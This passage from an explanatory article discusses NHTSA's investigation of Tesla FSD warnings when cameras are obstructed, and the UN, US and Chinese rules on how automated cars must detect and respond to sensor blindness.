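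Several of the questions concern the trade-off between false alarms and misses. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know why and whether anyone tested the effect on drivers. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed* reports that drivers found the repeated alerts distracting, especially in bad weather, and that the new display names the obstructed camera and suggests what to do. Telling drivers which camera to clean is a clear improvement. A silent yellow message is less distracting, but it is also easier to miss, and the warning matters most in bad weather.

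In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes caused more misses. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those on false alarms, driver alerts and the details of each crash.

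The public may not see all of Tesla's answers, because Tesla asked for confidential treatment of parts of its first response in 2024, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records another response with no public version. The investigation still seemed to be open in October 2026, when a timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) listed neither a recall nor a closure.

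### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, is the most specific international rule for self-driving cars. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, during which the driver may stop watching the traffic until the car signals for help. The system must continuously check itself for failures and confirm that its sensors still perform. For example, it can check that it has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared detection range since the start of the drive.

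That check is clever because it tests every stage from lens to detector. It would reveal a fully covered lens but not a small blocked patch, because the car could still detect a distant lorry in the next lane while the patch hid a pedestrian.

Regulation 157 also requires strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the detection range. The car may prevent the system from being switched on, slow down, or hand control back to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must stop itself. The manufacturer must also show that a single perception error does not lead to a hazardous event.

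UN Regulation 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, requires a warning light only after the system detects a non-electrical failure such as sensor blindness. Neither regulation specifies how large a blocked patch or how strong the noise must be before a car has to recognise it, so much depends on what the manufacturer declares and what the approval authority accepts.

These rules do not govern FSD in the United States, which does not apply UN vehicle regulations. American regulators mainly investigate crashes and require recalls. However, a US standard for automatic emergency braking, adopted in 2024, requires cars to detect malfunctions caused by sensor obstructions and warn the driver. Its original timetable gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. China published a mandatory standard for more highly automated cars in July 2026, which takes effect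 on 1 July 2027, according to Digital Trends.
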